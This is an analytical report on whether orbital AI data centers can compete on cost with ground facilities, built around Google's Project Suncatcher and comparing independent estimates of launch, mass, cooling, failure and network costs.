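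According to The Express Tribune, each satellite on the New Glenn flight Google has booked for 2029 will have about as much computing capacity as a data center rack. If it draws 100 kW, like a current AI rack, it will use a hundred times as much power as the prototype and will have to shed a hundred times as much heat, continuously.

Google's next step is to launch two satellites in 2027, with more power than the first one and a laser link between them. Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reports that the link is meant to show whether satellites can divide an AI task between them. The equipment stood still in Google's bench test, but both ends of the link will be moving in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a beam between satellites 5 km apart must not wander by more than about 5 mm at the far end. They note that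 commercial laser terminals already point this accurately over much longer distances, so pointing is probably not the riskiest part of the plan. Two satellites can't test the full cluster, in which a satellite may have eight close neighbors.

### Starcloud's earlier flight

The startup Starcloud ran a data center chip in orbit before Google. In November 2025 it launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a chip many companies use for AI work on the ground. OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’* reports that about a month later the satellite was running Google's Gemma model, and Starcloud had also trained a model on board.

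Two quite different chips, neither built for space, have now worked in orbit, which makes it less likely that Google was simply lucky. The training result is weaker evidence than it appears, because one chip can train only a small model. At the rate Google measured for Trillium, a single chip would average one silent error every six weeks, so a short training run would probably finish before the first error.

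### Cooling and shielding

Parts that protect or cool the chips add mass to the satellite. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram and five years of service, each extra kilogram per kilowatt adds $40 per kilowatt per year to the launched power price.

Radiators are likely to add the most. Beals told NPR that they are among the heaviest components of the prototype. The heat that one side of a panel gives off depends on its temperature in kelvins:

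heat radiated per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates heat and is 1 for a perfect radiator. A perfect panel radiates about 850 watts per square meter from one side at 77°C (350 K), but only 460 at 27°C. A panel in orbit also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth, so it removes less heat from the chips than these figures.

Information Age puts the heat a radiator can practically shed at about 300 watts per square meter, while a TPU produces more than 100,000. Each square centimeter of chip would therefore need more than 300 square centimeters of radiator. A 100 kW satellite would need about 333 square meters of radiator, more than its estimated 245 square meters of solar panel. The independent middle design described earlier assumes 500 watts per square meter, so it needs only 200 square meters. At that design's weight of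 4 kg per square meter, using the 300-watt figure instead would add 5.3 kg per kilowatt, or about $210 per kilowatt each year. The 300-watt figure is probably cautious, since it seems low for a hot radiator, but Information Age gives no temperature for it.

Google could shrink the radiators by running everything hotter, but hot electronics tend to fail sooner, and nobody can repair them in orbit.

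Shielding should add less. The 10 mm of aluminum that Google's team assumes weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a box around a server rack 2 m high, 1.2 m deep and 0.6 m wide would weigh about 230 kg. If the rack held 100 kW of computers, the box would add 2.3 kg per kilowatt, or about $90 per kilowatt per year. The satellite's structure provides part of this protection. But if Google spread the chips over a wide, flat satellite to cool them more easily, it would have a larger area to shield.

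### Failures and service life

Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that repairs could be 10 or even 100 times more costly and complex in orbit than on the ground. Google's team would launch spare chips instead of making repairs.

Buying 10% spares would cost roughly $500 per kilowatt per year, based on the figures used earlier, but launching them would cost much less. A spare that stays switched off until another chip fails needs no additional solar panels or radiators, so it adds only its own mass to the launch. If the computing equipment weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, an illustrative assumption, 10% spares add 1 kg per kilowatt, or $40 a year in launch costs.

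Without spares, the satellite would lose computing power as it aged. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, an average of 88% would be working over five years, and the launched power price per working kilowatt would rise from $810 to about $920. Google has published no failure rate for TPUs in orbit, and the beam test can't provide one because it measured only radiation effects. Vibration during launch and repeated heating and cooling could also break chips or their connections.

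The satellite's service life matters more than any of this. Cutting it from five years to three raises the launched power price from $810 to $1,350. The annual cost of building the satellite rises by the same proportion, so the independent estimate of $1,600 per kilowatt per year for everything except the computers would become about $2,670.

The next table compares these changes at Google's target price and at about $1,900 per kilogram, the low estimate for a full New Glenn in a sun-synchronous orbit. It starts from a satellite with the mass per kilowatt of a Starlink v2 mini.

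| Change to the satellite | Added mass (kg/kW) | Added launch price per kW per year at $200/kg | At about $1,900/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiators that shed 300 watts per square meter instead of 500 | 5.3 | $210 | $2,000 |
| Shielding around a full-size rack | 2.3 | $90 | $880 |
| Spares for 10% of the computing equipment | 1 | $40 | $380 |
| Three years of service instead of five | 0 | $540 | $5,200 |

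The beam test suggests that Trillium could withstand ten years of radiation. Doubling the satellite's life to ten years would halve the launched power price to $405. But chips improve quickly, and a ten-year-old TPU would do far less work per kilowatt than a new one. A company can replace old chips in a ground data center, but in orbit it would have to keep them or launch another satellite.

### The missing mass and building cost

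The beam test and the satellites launched so far don't show how much a rack-scale satellite would weigh. Even the prototype's mass would be a poor guide, because every satellite needs a frame, a radio and a control system, and these weigh a lot relative to a single kilowatt of power, as they do on OneWeb's satellites. The 2027 pair will have more power and should be a somewhat better guide.

Mass per kilowatt could easily affect cost more than the radiators, shielding and spares in the table combined. At $200 per kilogram, those three add about $340 per kilowatt per year, while going from the Starlink ratio to the middle design's 41 kg per kilowatt adds more than $800.

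The building cost is just as uncertain. If the independent estimate of $8 million per megawatt is $1 million too low, the satellite costs another $200 per kilowatt per year over five years. For a satellite as light as a Starlink, that equals a rise of about $50 per kilogram in the launch price, a quarter of Google's target.

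## Independent estimates of full cost

Google's $200 calculation covers only launch and electricity. Analysts who also count the satellites, buildings, chips and failures estimate that orbital computing in 2026 would cost from 1.5 to more than 4 times as much as computing on the ground. For the 2030s, their estimates range from about 20% cheaper to 80% more expensive.

### The cost of a ground data center

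According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, a 1 GW AI data center costs $35–60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for energy.

| Building cost of a 1 GW data center | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 12–20 |
| Electrical equipment | 14–18 |
| Cooling | 5–10 |
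| Land and construction | 7–12 |
| Networking | 1–2 |
| Water and utilities | 0.5–1 |

The energy figure is consistent with its source data. Epoch AI uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an overhead factor of 1.14, and an average power draw of 71% of the computers' maximum. For a million kilowatts, that comes to $0.59 billion a year.

Estimates of building costs agree less well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical data center at $44 billion per gigawatt, which is within van Berkel's range, but $30 billion of that is computing hardware and $14 billion is everything else. In van Berkel's table, everything except computing and networking costs $26.5–41 billion. Epoch AI's split is more believable, because SemiAnalysis estimates about $12.5 billion per gigawatt for the same items and JLL's average building costs $11.3 billion. The split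 matters because a company needs the chips whether it builds on the ground or in orbit, so orbit can save money only on the rest.

Free sunlight would save about $3 billion over five years. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running the whole data center costs $8.5 billion a year, or $42.5 billion over the same period, so the saving is about 7%. To compete, an orbital data center must also cost less than the power equipment, cooling and buildings it replaces.

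### Launching a gigawatt

If satellites weigh 10 to 20 kg per kilowatt, 1 GW of them weighs 10,000 to 20,000 tons. By the writer's arithmetic, launching them would cost $2–4 billion at $200 per kilogram, or about $15–50 billion at New Glenn's reported prices of $1,500 to $2,450 per kilogram. At New Glenn's prices, launch alone could cost more than a complete ground data center, including its chips.

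Van Berkel uses the bottom of this range, 10,000 tons and $2 billion, and calls the cost modest. The mass is based on Elon Musk's statement that satellites could supply 100 kW per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel's table of Starlink satellites lists 20 kg per kilowatt for the two newest models, neither of which carries AI computers.

In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates mass from the physics of each part and finds that the solar panels, batteries and radiators alone weigh about 29 kg per kilowatt, and the whole satellite 34 to 59 kg. For 1 MW of computing, the design has 5,640 square meters of solar panel and 2,500 square meters of radiator. The panel area per kilowatt is more than twice the earlier estimate for Google's satellites, partly because Turyshev allows for the cells wearing out. Launching 1 GW of these satellites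 at Google's target price would cost about $7–12 billion.

### BCG's 20-year comparison

*Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a study for the consultancy BCG, estimates that owning and running a data center for 20 years would cost $660–750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230–300 million on the ground, making orbit 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. The study assumes that launch costs $1,500 per kilogram and that engineers have already solved the technical and manufacturing problems.

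Launch makes up only about a fifth of the orbital total. Without it, orbit would still cost about $530–600 million per megawatt, at least twice as much as a ground data center. Chips make up roughly half of the orbital total, or $330–375 million, which is more than the full cost of the ground data center, including its chips. The consultants must therefore assume that an orbital operator buys far more chips, or much more expensive ones. Satellite failures are a likely reason, because an operator who can't repair a satellite may have to retire it with working chips on board.

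The consultants' forecasts show how much failures matter:

| Scenario | Satellite failure rate | Orbital cost relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 costs | not specified | 2.5–3 times |
| Launch 67% cheaper, satellites 50% lighter | 30% | 1.8 times |
| Same | 20% | 1.6 times |
| Same | 10% | 1.5 times |
| Fully reusable Starship, larger satellites | 10% | 1.2 times |
| Same | 5% | 1.1 times |

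The consultants expect the 67% and 50% reductions within five to ten years. Together, these would cut launch costs per kilowatt by five-sixths, but orbital computing would still be at least 50% more expensive than ground data centers. Reducing the failure rate from 30% to 10% would remove more than a third of the remaining premium.

The 30% rate may be too pessimistic. Elbert and colleagues write that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days in low orbit, but Google's beam test suggests shielded chips would withstand the radiation for years. Satellites can still fail for other reasons, such as a broken pump or a panel that doesn't unfold.

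### SemiAnalysis and Bain

SemiAnalysis starts from a much smaller unit, two servers with 16 of Nvidia's B300 chips, drawing 30.5 kW. The computing hardware costs about $980,000 whether it is in orbit or on the ground. Everything else costs $382,000 on the ground and $3.1 million in orbit, including $1.6 million for launch.

The gap in yearly cost is wider still, because the satellite lasts five years and the building 15, and because SemiAnalysis assumes that investors want a 15% return on the riskier orbital project, compared with 10.3% on the ground. Including operating costs, a chip costs $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for spare chips and interruptions from radiation raises these figures to $10.91 and $2.49, making the orbital chip more than four times as expensive.

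Launch accounts for about half of the orbital cost, excluding computing hardware. Removing it would lower the $8.64 to about $5.40, still 2.3 times the ground cost, because the satellite itself costs about $1.5 million, or $49 per watt. A company making thousands of satellites would pay much less for each one, and SemiAnalysis considers a few 30 kW satellites far too small a project to be economical.

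SemiAnalysis expects the premium to shrink to about 30% by the early 2030s and to vanish around 2040. In its "Elon Musk" scenario, orbital and ground costs nearly match by the early 2030s, largely because ground data centers become harder and more expensive to build. It describes both forecasts as optimistic. SemiAnalysis sells the model behind these figures, so it benefits from interest in the subject regardless of which option is cheaper.

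Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* gives a much smaller premium of about 50% per kilowatt for a 100 MW system. Bain thinks orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s if launch falls to $50–100 per kilogram. It puts the current cost of a Falcon 9 launch at about $600 per kilogram, which is a fraction of what customers pay and near the low end of outside estimates of SpaceX's own cost. If the 50% premium rests on that figure, it is a better estimate for SpaceX than for Google.

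Bain's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Bain says that launching 1 GW would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights and cost more than the computing hardware. But at 23 tons per flight and $600 per kilogram, those flights would cost about $14 billion, less than half of Epoch AI's $30 billion figure for hardware. The 50% premium is therefore weaker evidence than the two larger estimates.

### The $51 billion estimate

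IBM puts the cost of building a 1 GW orbital data center and running it for five years at around $51 billion, compared with $16 billion on the ground. Both numbers come from a web calculator by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda. *Data centres in space* (2026), an article in The Economist, gives the inputs as a launch price of $500 per kilogram, 37 watts of power per kilogram of satellite, and a satellite building cost of $22 per watt. Chips would add $15–30 billion to either total.

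IBM says the estimate uses current launch prices, but $500 is about a third of the $1,500 that the Economist article gives for Falcon Heavy. Using $1,500 would add $27 billion, for a total of about $78 billion. *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* reports a lower baseline of $42.4 billion, but this also comes from McCalip's calculator, with different settings, so the two estimates don't confirm each other.

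With McCalip's inputs, the satellites cost $22 billion to build and about $13.5 billion to launch. Spares and other costs presumably account for the remaining $15.6 billion. Building the satellites alone costs more than the whole $15.9 billion ground data center, so orbit would cost more even if launch were free.

McCalip based his figures of $22 per watt and 27 kg per kilowatt on Starlink. Philip Johnston, chief executive of Starcloud, argues that an AI satellite should be cheaper and lighter because it doesn't need Starlink's expensive ground antennas or precise pointing. He told The Economist that Starcloud is aiming for less than $5 per watt and about 14 kg per kilowatt. With those figures, the calculator's orbital total falls to $16.7 billion at a launch price of $500 per kilogram, 5% more than the ground total. At $200 per kilogram, it falls to $12.1 billion, almost a quarter less than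 the ground total.

The strongest favorable case with published inputs is in McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*. Johnston says that orbital computing would be competitive at launch prices of around $500 per kilogram, and that its infrastructure could cost under $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12–15 million for data centers on the ground in the United States. The ground figure is reasonable, but the orbital figure is a target for satellites Starcloud has not yet built. The company's first satellite overheated when its chip ran continuously, and the estimate assumes that a new folding radiator will work.

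Starcloud may be right about chip failures. McCalip assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year. Johnston says the chips worked better in orbit than expected but won't give exact figures. If only 5% failed each year, the estimated cost would drop from $12.1 billion to $11.1 billion. The satellite's price has a much larger effect on the total.

### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought, a research organization, produced the estimate here that is most favorable to orbital data centers, apart from those by companies selling them. It compared three ground and three orbital data centers of 1 GW, each with $25.6 billion of computing hardware. The totals cover five years, and the last column excludes the cost of that hardware.

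| Scenario | Total (billions) | Without computing hardware (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 | $12.0 |
| Ground, solar panels and batteries | $42.5 | $16.9 |
| Ground, solar panels and gas | $36.8 | $11.2 |
| Orbit, $250 per kg | $48.2 | $22.6 |
| Orbit, $100 per kg, hardware 17% lighter | $35.0 | $9.4 |
| Orbit, $50 per kg, hardware 54% lighter | $30.3 | $4.7 |

Forethought concludes that orbital computing could match the cost of ground data centers at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram. The break-even price may be a little higher based on Forethought's own inputs. Its radiator figures imply a mass of about 35 kg per kilowatt in the $100 case, so each additional $100 per kilogram adds roughly $4.8 billion to the total cost, including an allowance for failures. At Google's target of $200 per kilogram, the total would be about $40 billion, 6% more than a data center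 on the grid.

Forethought also calculated when solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than solar power on the ground:

launch price at which costs match = (ground power system − orbital panels) ÷ mass of the panels

The ground system of solar panels with gas backup costs $5,590 per kilowatt over five years. Orbital panels like Starlink's cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kg per kilowatt, so the two systems cost the same at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. This break-even price is higher than the one for the whole data center because the power comparison leaves out the radiators, the rest of the satellite and failures. The comparison also assumes that the ground data center supplies its own power. Five years of grid electricity at Epoch AI's price costs about $3,650 per kilowatt, which lowers the break-even launch price to $140 per kilogram.

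A second difficulty is that Forethought's launch figures are SpaceX's costs rather than the prices it would charge. A Starship that flies ten times, carrying 150 tons each time, would cost about $14 million per flight, or $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX kept half of the price as margin, Google would pay about $190 per kilogram. To offer Google $100 at the same margin, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about 25 times, which is Forethought's optimistic case.

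Forethought's satellites are also very cheap. Subtracting launch and the failure allowance from its totals leaves about $3–5 per watt for building them. A commenter on the report objects that $4 billion has to buy propulsion, guidance, laser links, batteries, assembly and testing as well as the frame. McCalip's estimate for Starlink satellites, which SpaceX already mass-produces, supports the objection because it is at least four times Forethought's figure.

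In the other direction, Forethought may overstate the cost of failures. It uses a Meta data center's failure rate of 9% a year, which means 38% of the chips have failed after five years. It then adds 38% to the cost of launch and everything else except the chips. But most of the chips that fail would work for part of the five years, and on average about 80% of all the chips would be working. An operator could make up for the failures with 25% more satellites, although it would also have to buy the extra chips.

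Forethought published its estimate in May 2026, when SpaceX had not yet caught or reused a Starship upper stage. Forethought expected orbital data centers to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stayed on schedule, but thought they were unlikely to supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

### Assumptions behind the disagreement

The table compares the main inputs. The masses and satellite building costs for BCG, Forethought and SemiAnalysis are derived from their other figures. These building costs exclude chips and launch, and BCG's is based on the operator replacing its satellites every five years.

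| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Mass (kg/kW) | Satellite building cost per watt | Satellite life | Chips included | Orbital cost relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | $1,400–1,800 | 29–37 | $49 | 5 years | Yes | 4.4 times |
| Elbert and colleagues, 2026 | $1,500 | 20 | about $50 | 5–7 years | Yes | 2.5–3 times |
| McCalip's calculator | $500 | 27 | $22 | 5 years | No | 3.2 times |
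| Same, with Starcloud's inputs | $500 | 14 | $5 | 5 years | No | 1.05 times |
| Same, with cheaper launch | $200 | 14 | $5 | 5 years | No | 0.76 times |
| Forethought, cautious | $250 | 44 | about $5 | 5 years | Yes | 1.3 times |
| Forethought, middle | $100 | 35 | about $3 | 5 years | Yes | 0.93 times |

Satellite life hardly varies between the estimates, so it explains little of their disagreement. Mass varies by a factor of about three, launch price by up to 18 and building cost by about 16. Building cost deserves the most attention because nobody has sold an AI satellite of this size, and there isn't yet enough public evidence to tell whether $5 or $50 per watt is closer to the real cost. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study with funding from the European Space Agency, concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but leaves a full cost comparison to future work.

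Including the chips shrinks any relative difference in cost, because it adds the same large sum to both sides. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for computing hardware to McCalip's totals reduces the cost of orbit from 3.2 times that of the ground to about 1.8 times, but the difference is still $35 billion.

The lowest estimates of satellite mass and cost come from people with a commercial interest. Starcloud wants to sell orbital computing, and its backers include Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt is lower than any in the table. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that SpaceX has tied most of its future value to a plan for a million computing satellites. Musk could also receive up to 302 million SpaceX shares for building data centers in space on an enormous scale, according to SemiAnalysis.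 These people know more about satellites than most outside analysts, but their figures are targets, and they gain if investors believe them.

### Why cheaper launches may not be enough

Turyshev sets out the condition that an orbital data center has to meet:

(launch price + building cost per kilogram) × mass per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

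If ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt and the satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match that cost, before communications and operations. At Epoch AI's figure of $14,000 per kilowatt, the limit is $350 per kilogram. McCalip's Starlink figures imply a building cost of about $814 per kilogram, so a satellite built at that cost would exceed the $350 limit even with a free launch.

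Turyshev's condition doesn't include ground electricity, and it compares a satellite with a building that lasts much longer. A yearly comparison can correct for both. Epoch AI converts upfront costs into yearly costs, including interest, by multiplying them by 0.13 for long-lived facilities and 0.24 for servers. At the 0.13 rate, the $14 billion of ground infrastructure costs $1.82 billion a year. Energy adds $0.59 billion, and labor, maintenance, taxes and similar costs add about $0.3 billion based on van Berkel's figures, for a total of about $2.71 billion a year.

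Satellites wear out about as fast as servers, so dividing $2.71 billion by 0.24 gives the amount an operator could spend on building and launching the satellites. That is about $11.3 billion per gigawatt, or $11.30 per watt. The table subtracts launch costs from this amount. It leaves out spares, ground stations and satellite operations, all of which would lower the results.

| Launch price per kg | Highest affordable building cost at 20 kg/kW | At 41 kg/kW |
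|---|---|---|
| Free | $11.30 per watt | $11.30 per watt |
| $100 | $9.30 | $7.20 |
| $200 | $7.30 | $3.10 |
| $500 | $1.30 | none |
| $1,900 | none | none |

These limits allow higher orbital costs than the earlier example of construction costs did, mainly because interest adds a lot to the cost of a building that takes decades to pay off. Even so, a satellite at Starlink's $22 per watt is too expensive at every launch price. A satellite at Starcloud's $5 per watt would be cheap enough at a launch price of $200 per kilogram if it were light, but not if it weighed 41 kg per kilowatt.

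*The $200/kg Threshold* estimates costs for heavier satellites. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, building and launching its middle design would cost $16.28 million per megawatt, compared with $10–14 million for a ground data center building, which also lasts longer. Even at that launch price, the satellites would have to become lighter or cheaper to build to match the cost on the ground.

### Network limits on training

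All these comparisons treat a kilowatt of computing in orbit as equal to one on the ground. That is reasonable for inference (running a finished model to answer queries), but much less so for training a large model.

In the method van Berkel considers, each rack holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the training text. After every step, the racks average the changes they have computed for the model, which keeps the copies identical. This averaging sends a huge amount of data across the network.

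A standard measure of a network's capacity is its bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of its machines. Ground data centers use layers of switches that let any rack reach any other in a few steps. But a satellite in van Berkel's designs has laser links only to its four or six nearest neighbors, so data going farther has to pass from one satellite to the next.

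Van Berkel compared 8,000 ground racks with 8,000 satellites, enough for roughly 1 GW in each case, training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The network sets an upper limit on speed:

highest training speed = bisection bandwidth × calculations per byte that crosses the middle

Each parameter takes about six calculations per token (a word or fragment of text), and the racks exchange about 12 bytes per parameter at every step. With a million tokens per step, that is about 500,000 calculations per byte exchanged. The next table applies the formula to van Berkel's networks and to Google's proposed 10-terabit links. Computing speeds are in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second.

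| Network of 8,000 machines | Bisection bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Highest training speed (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground data center | 28,800 | 2,000 (limited by the chips) |
| Flat formation, Starlink's 100-gigabit links | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Cube formation, same links | 10 | 5 |
| Flat formation, 10-terabit links | 224 | 112 |
| Cube formation, same links | 1,000 | 500 |

With Starlink's links, training would be hundreds of times slower than on the ground, and Van Berkel roughly estimates that it would cost more than 100 times as much. Google's links would greatly narrow the gap, but training in orbit would still run at no more than 6% to 25% of the ground speed. The actual speed would be lower, because the usual averaging methods send data across the middle of the network more than once and each hop between satellites adds a delay. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic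 for cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit.

Smaller jobs would slow down less. For Google's illustrative cluster of 81 satellites with 10-terabit links, the formula gives about 11 exaflops, compared with 20 for 81 ground racks. A cluster that size might train a modest model at about half the ground speed, or more slowly if the model needs smaller steps.

Inference needs only a few racks at a time. Van Berkel expects more efficient chips to let a single satellite run a trillion-parameter model, which would remove the need for fast links between satellites. Forethought and Bain & Company also expect inference to move to orbit before training. The limit on training still leaves a large market. BCG estimates that inference that can tolerate delays, such as bulk document processing or video generation, will make up 40–45% of the AI data center market by 2030.

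The consultants forecast that orbital data centers will capture 10–15% of the whole market by 2040, worth $240–320 billion a year, even though they will still cost more than those on the ground. The consultants also count on governments that want to keep sensitive data off foreign networks, and on satellite operators that want to process images before sending them down. Turyshev likewise considers processing data already in space a credible early use. Those customers may have good reasons to pay extra, but a company translating documents overnight has little reason to. Most of the forecast market would therefore probably depend on orbital data centers matching ground prices.

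## Cost warnings and replies in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, most of the people reporters quoted on the cost of orbital computing, including two Google managers, expected it to remain more expensive than ground computing for years. They disagreed widely about how much more expensive, and many had a financial interest in the answer.

### Warnings around the booking

The Reuters story on the New Glenn booking, printed in The Express Tribune, ends with a caution from unnamed experts that high launch costs, engineering hurdles and limited satellite production could keep orbital data centers years from commercial use. Reuters gives no figures to support this, so the caution is evidence of little more than a common opinion.

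Other reporters did name people who raise the same problems. Jeff Thornburg, chief executive of the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems, told Fortune (2026) in February that using the Sun's energy in orbit was a "no-brainer". But he doubted that anyone could do it quickly or on a large scale, because orbital data centers would need "ginormous" solar arrays that do not yet exist. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* that these arrays would also be heavy and expensive to launch. The same article cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX has cut launch costs to about $1,000 per kilogram. A customer filling a Falcon Heavy pays more than twice that, so launch cost is a larger obstacle for Google than ARK's estimate suggests.

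Slava Turyshev, the NASA physicist whose mass calculations appear above, is harsher about the companies. Tomaswick (2026) reports in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* that Turyshev thinks they are basing business plans on back-of-the-envelope calculations that look good on paper, and expects physical constraints to hold the technology back for a long time. This testimony is more useful than most because Turyshev has published the mass calculations and has no obvious commercial stake in the question.

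### Corio's factor of 100

About three weeks before the booking, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, warned that an orbital data center might cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. She was speaking at a conference in Napa Valley run by The Information, which first reported the remark. According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, she advised the industry to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial."

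Corio has published no calculation, so the figure can only be tested against other people's costs. The table below tests it with deliberately pessimistic inputs for a gigawatt in orbit: satellites that weigh 41 kg per kilowatt, a launch price of $3,050 per kilogram, and SemiAnalysis's building cost of $49 per watt. Computing hardware adds $30 billion. The ground costs come from Epoch AI, except for electricity, which comes from the cheapest case in Google's paper.

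| Comparison | Ground cost | 100 times the ground cost | Estimated orbital cost | Orbit relative to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete 1 GW data center | $44 billion | $4.4 trillion | $204 billion | 4.6 times |
| Same, without computing hardware | $14 billion | $1.4 trillion | $174 billion | 12 times |
| 1 kW of electricity for a year, from five 100 kW satellites | $570 | $57,000 | $53,800 | 94 times |
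| One 1 kW satellite, launch only | $44,000 | $4.4 million | $1.4 million | 32 times |

For a complete gigawatt, a factor of 100 is far too high. If the satellites had the same mass per watt as a Starlink, launching them at $3,050 per kilogram would cost about $63 billion, or 1.4 times as much as a complete ground facility. Launching the heavier satellites assumed in the table would cost about $125 billion, or 2.8 times as much. For the total to reach 100 times the ground cost, or $4.4 trillion, the satellites would have to cost more than $4,200 per watt to build, almost 90 times SemiAnalysis's figure, which is already among the highest. SemiAnalysis says only that orbital computing costs "several times more" with today's technology.

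The figure is believable for small, early satellites. In the third row of the table, Google pays $110 million for a New Glenn carrying only five satellites. Building and launching them would cost 94 times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest ground electricity. Corio is responsible for energy, so she may have meant the cost of supplying power, although reports describe her remark as a comparison of whole data centers.

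The last row describes a satellite with as much power as the one Google launched in October. For illustration, we assume that it has a mass of 200 kg and launches at SpaceX's price for a shared flight. If building, testing and operating it cost another $3 million, which is plausible for a spacecraft built one at a time, the satellite would cost 100 times as much per kilowatt as a ground data center. That multiple is a poor guide to what the ten-thousandth satellite would cost.

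Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* says outside experts share Corio's concern, but its example is Brandon Lucia's remark to NPR about repairs in orbit, not an estimate of a whole data center's cost.

### How investors used the remark

Jim Chanos, a well-known short seller (an investor who bets on share prices falling), left out Corio's "up to" and read her remark as $5 trillion per gigawatt. He wrote that the gap between her view and the estimates of SpaceX's managers and supporters "should give pause" to anyone modeling the business. Chanos got his figure by multiplying a ground cost of $50 billion by the full 100, which treats the top of a range as the expected value. Corio gave no lower end or average, so nobody can derive an expected cost from her remark.

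TIKR, a stock research service, made a more careful calculation, using a statement SpaceX's chief financial officer made to investors in October that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates. TIKR calculated that if capacity in orbit cost 100 times as much and earned the same rent, it would take up to a century to pay for itself. At 10 times the cost, a tenth of Corio's ceiling, it would take about a decade.

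In both cases the satellites would wear out, after about five years, before they had paid for themselves. But the independent cost models give a different answer. In SemiAnalysis's example, servers in orbit cost about three times as much upfront as servers on the ground, including the chips. If the ground servers pay for themselves in a year, the orbital ones take about three, which leaves two years of profit. Rents would have to stay at their 2026 level for that long, and the same money would earn far more on the ground. On these terms, the satellites can pay for themselves only if orbital servers cost less than five times as much upfront as ground servers, and Corio's remark doesn't show whether they do.

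Chanos had opposed the idea long before Corio spoke. According to Shaikh (2026), he called it "absurd" in February and gave a better reason: electricity costs only about 6–7% of what companies earn by renting out AI chips, so sunlight in orbit could save an operator no more than that share of revenue. The argument is hard to answer on cost alone, but it doesn't cover companies that can't get a power connection at any price.

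### What the executives expect

Travis Beals, who directs Suncatcher, told NPR on the day of the October launch that he did not expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years, according to TechRadar. His forecast would put cost parity no earlier than autumn 2031, two and a half years after the New Glenn flight. Because Beals has good reason to promote the project, his caution carries more weight than a rival's would. His forecast is also compatible with Corio's remark about the cost of orbital data centers, since he was addressing when that cost might fall below the cost on the ground.

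Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sounds much more optimistic. After Google announced Suncatcher in 2025, he said he had "no doubt" that in a decade or so people would see space as "a more normal way to build data centers", according to Fortune. That would be around 2035, when Google's paper projects that launch prices will reach $200 per kilogram. Pichai did not say that orbit would be cheaper by then. Still, none of the three Google managers has predicted that orbit will be competitive this decade.

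Elon Musk said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two years, or "three at the latest", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If he is right, computing in orbit will already be cheaper than on the ground when Google's satellites launch in 2029. None of the independent models supports that date, and Musk's pay and SpaceX's market value of roughly $1.8 trillion depend partly on orbital computing.

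SpaceX was more guarded in its stock market listing documents. According to TechRadar, the company listed "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" among the risks and acknowledged that computing in orbit might never be a workable business. The warning shows that SpaceX's managers were unwilling to promise in a legal document what Musk says in public. It doesn't prove that they privately doubt the plan, because companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

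Earlier in the year, executives at two companies that buy or sell ground computing on a large scale dismissed orbital data centers. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called them "ridiculous" under current conditions. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said they were "pretty far" from reality and "just not economical" because of the massive cost of launching a payload, according to Saha in *‘Blue Origin is not just reacting to SpaceX’*. Both companies compete with Musk's in AI, and Amazon has invested heavily in ground data centers. But Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also owns Blue Origin, so Garman's interests are mixed. Both men were describing conditions in 2026, and little of what they said conflicts with Pichai's forecast for the mid-2030s.

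Saha also quotes Pravin Pradeep of the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, who calls the business case "long-dated". Pradeep thinks it depends on lower launch costs, more frequent flights, and better networks and computers in space. He considers New Glenn's flight frequency a bigger issue than its capacity, and the rocket's flight record supports this.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, held 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, Bloomberg reported. At a market value of $1.8 trillion, that share would be worth about $110 billion, although SpaceX has since issued new shares, which reduces the percentage. Alphabet therefore gains if investors believe in orbital data centers, even if Google never builds one. Corio's warning went against that interest, but it suited her own job, which is to find power for data centers on the ground.

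### Paying more to get capacity sooner

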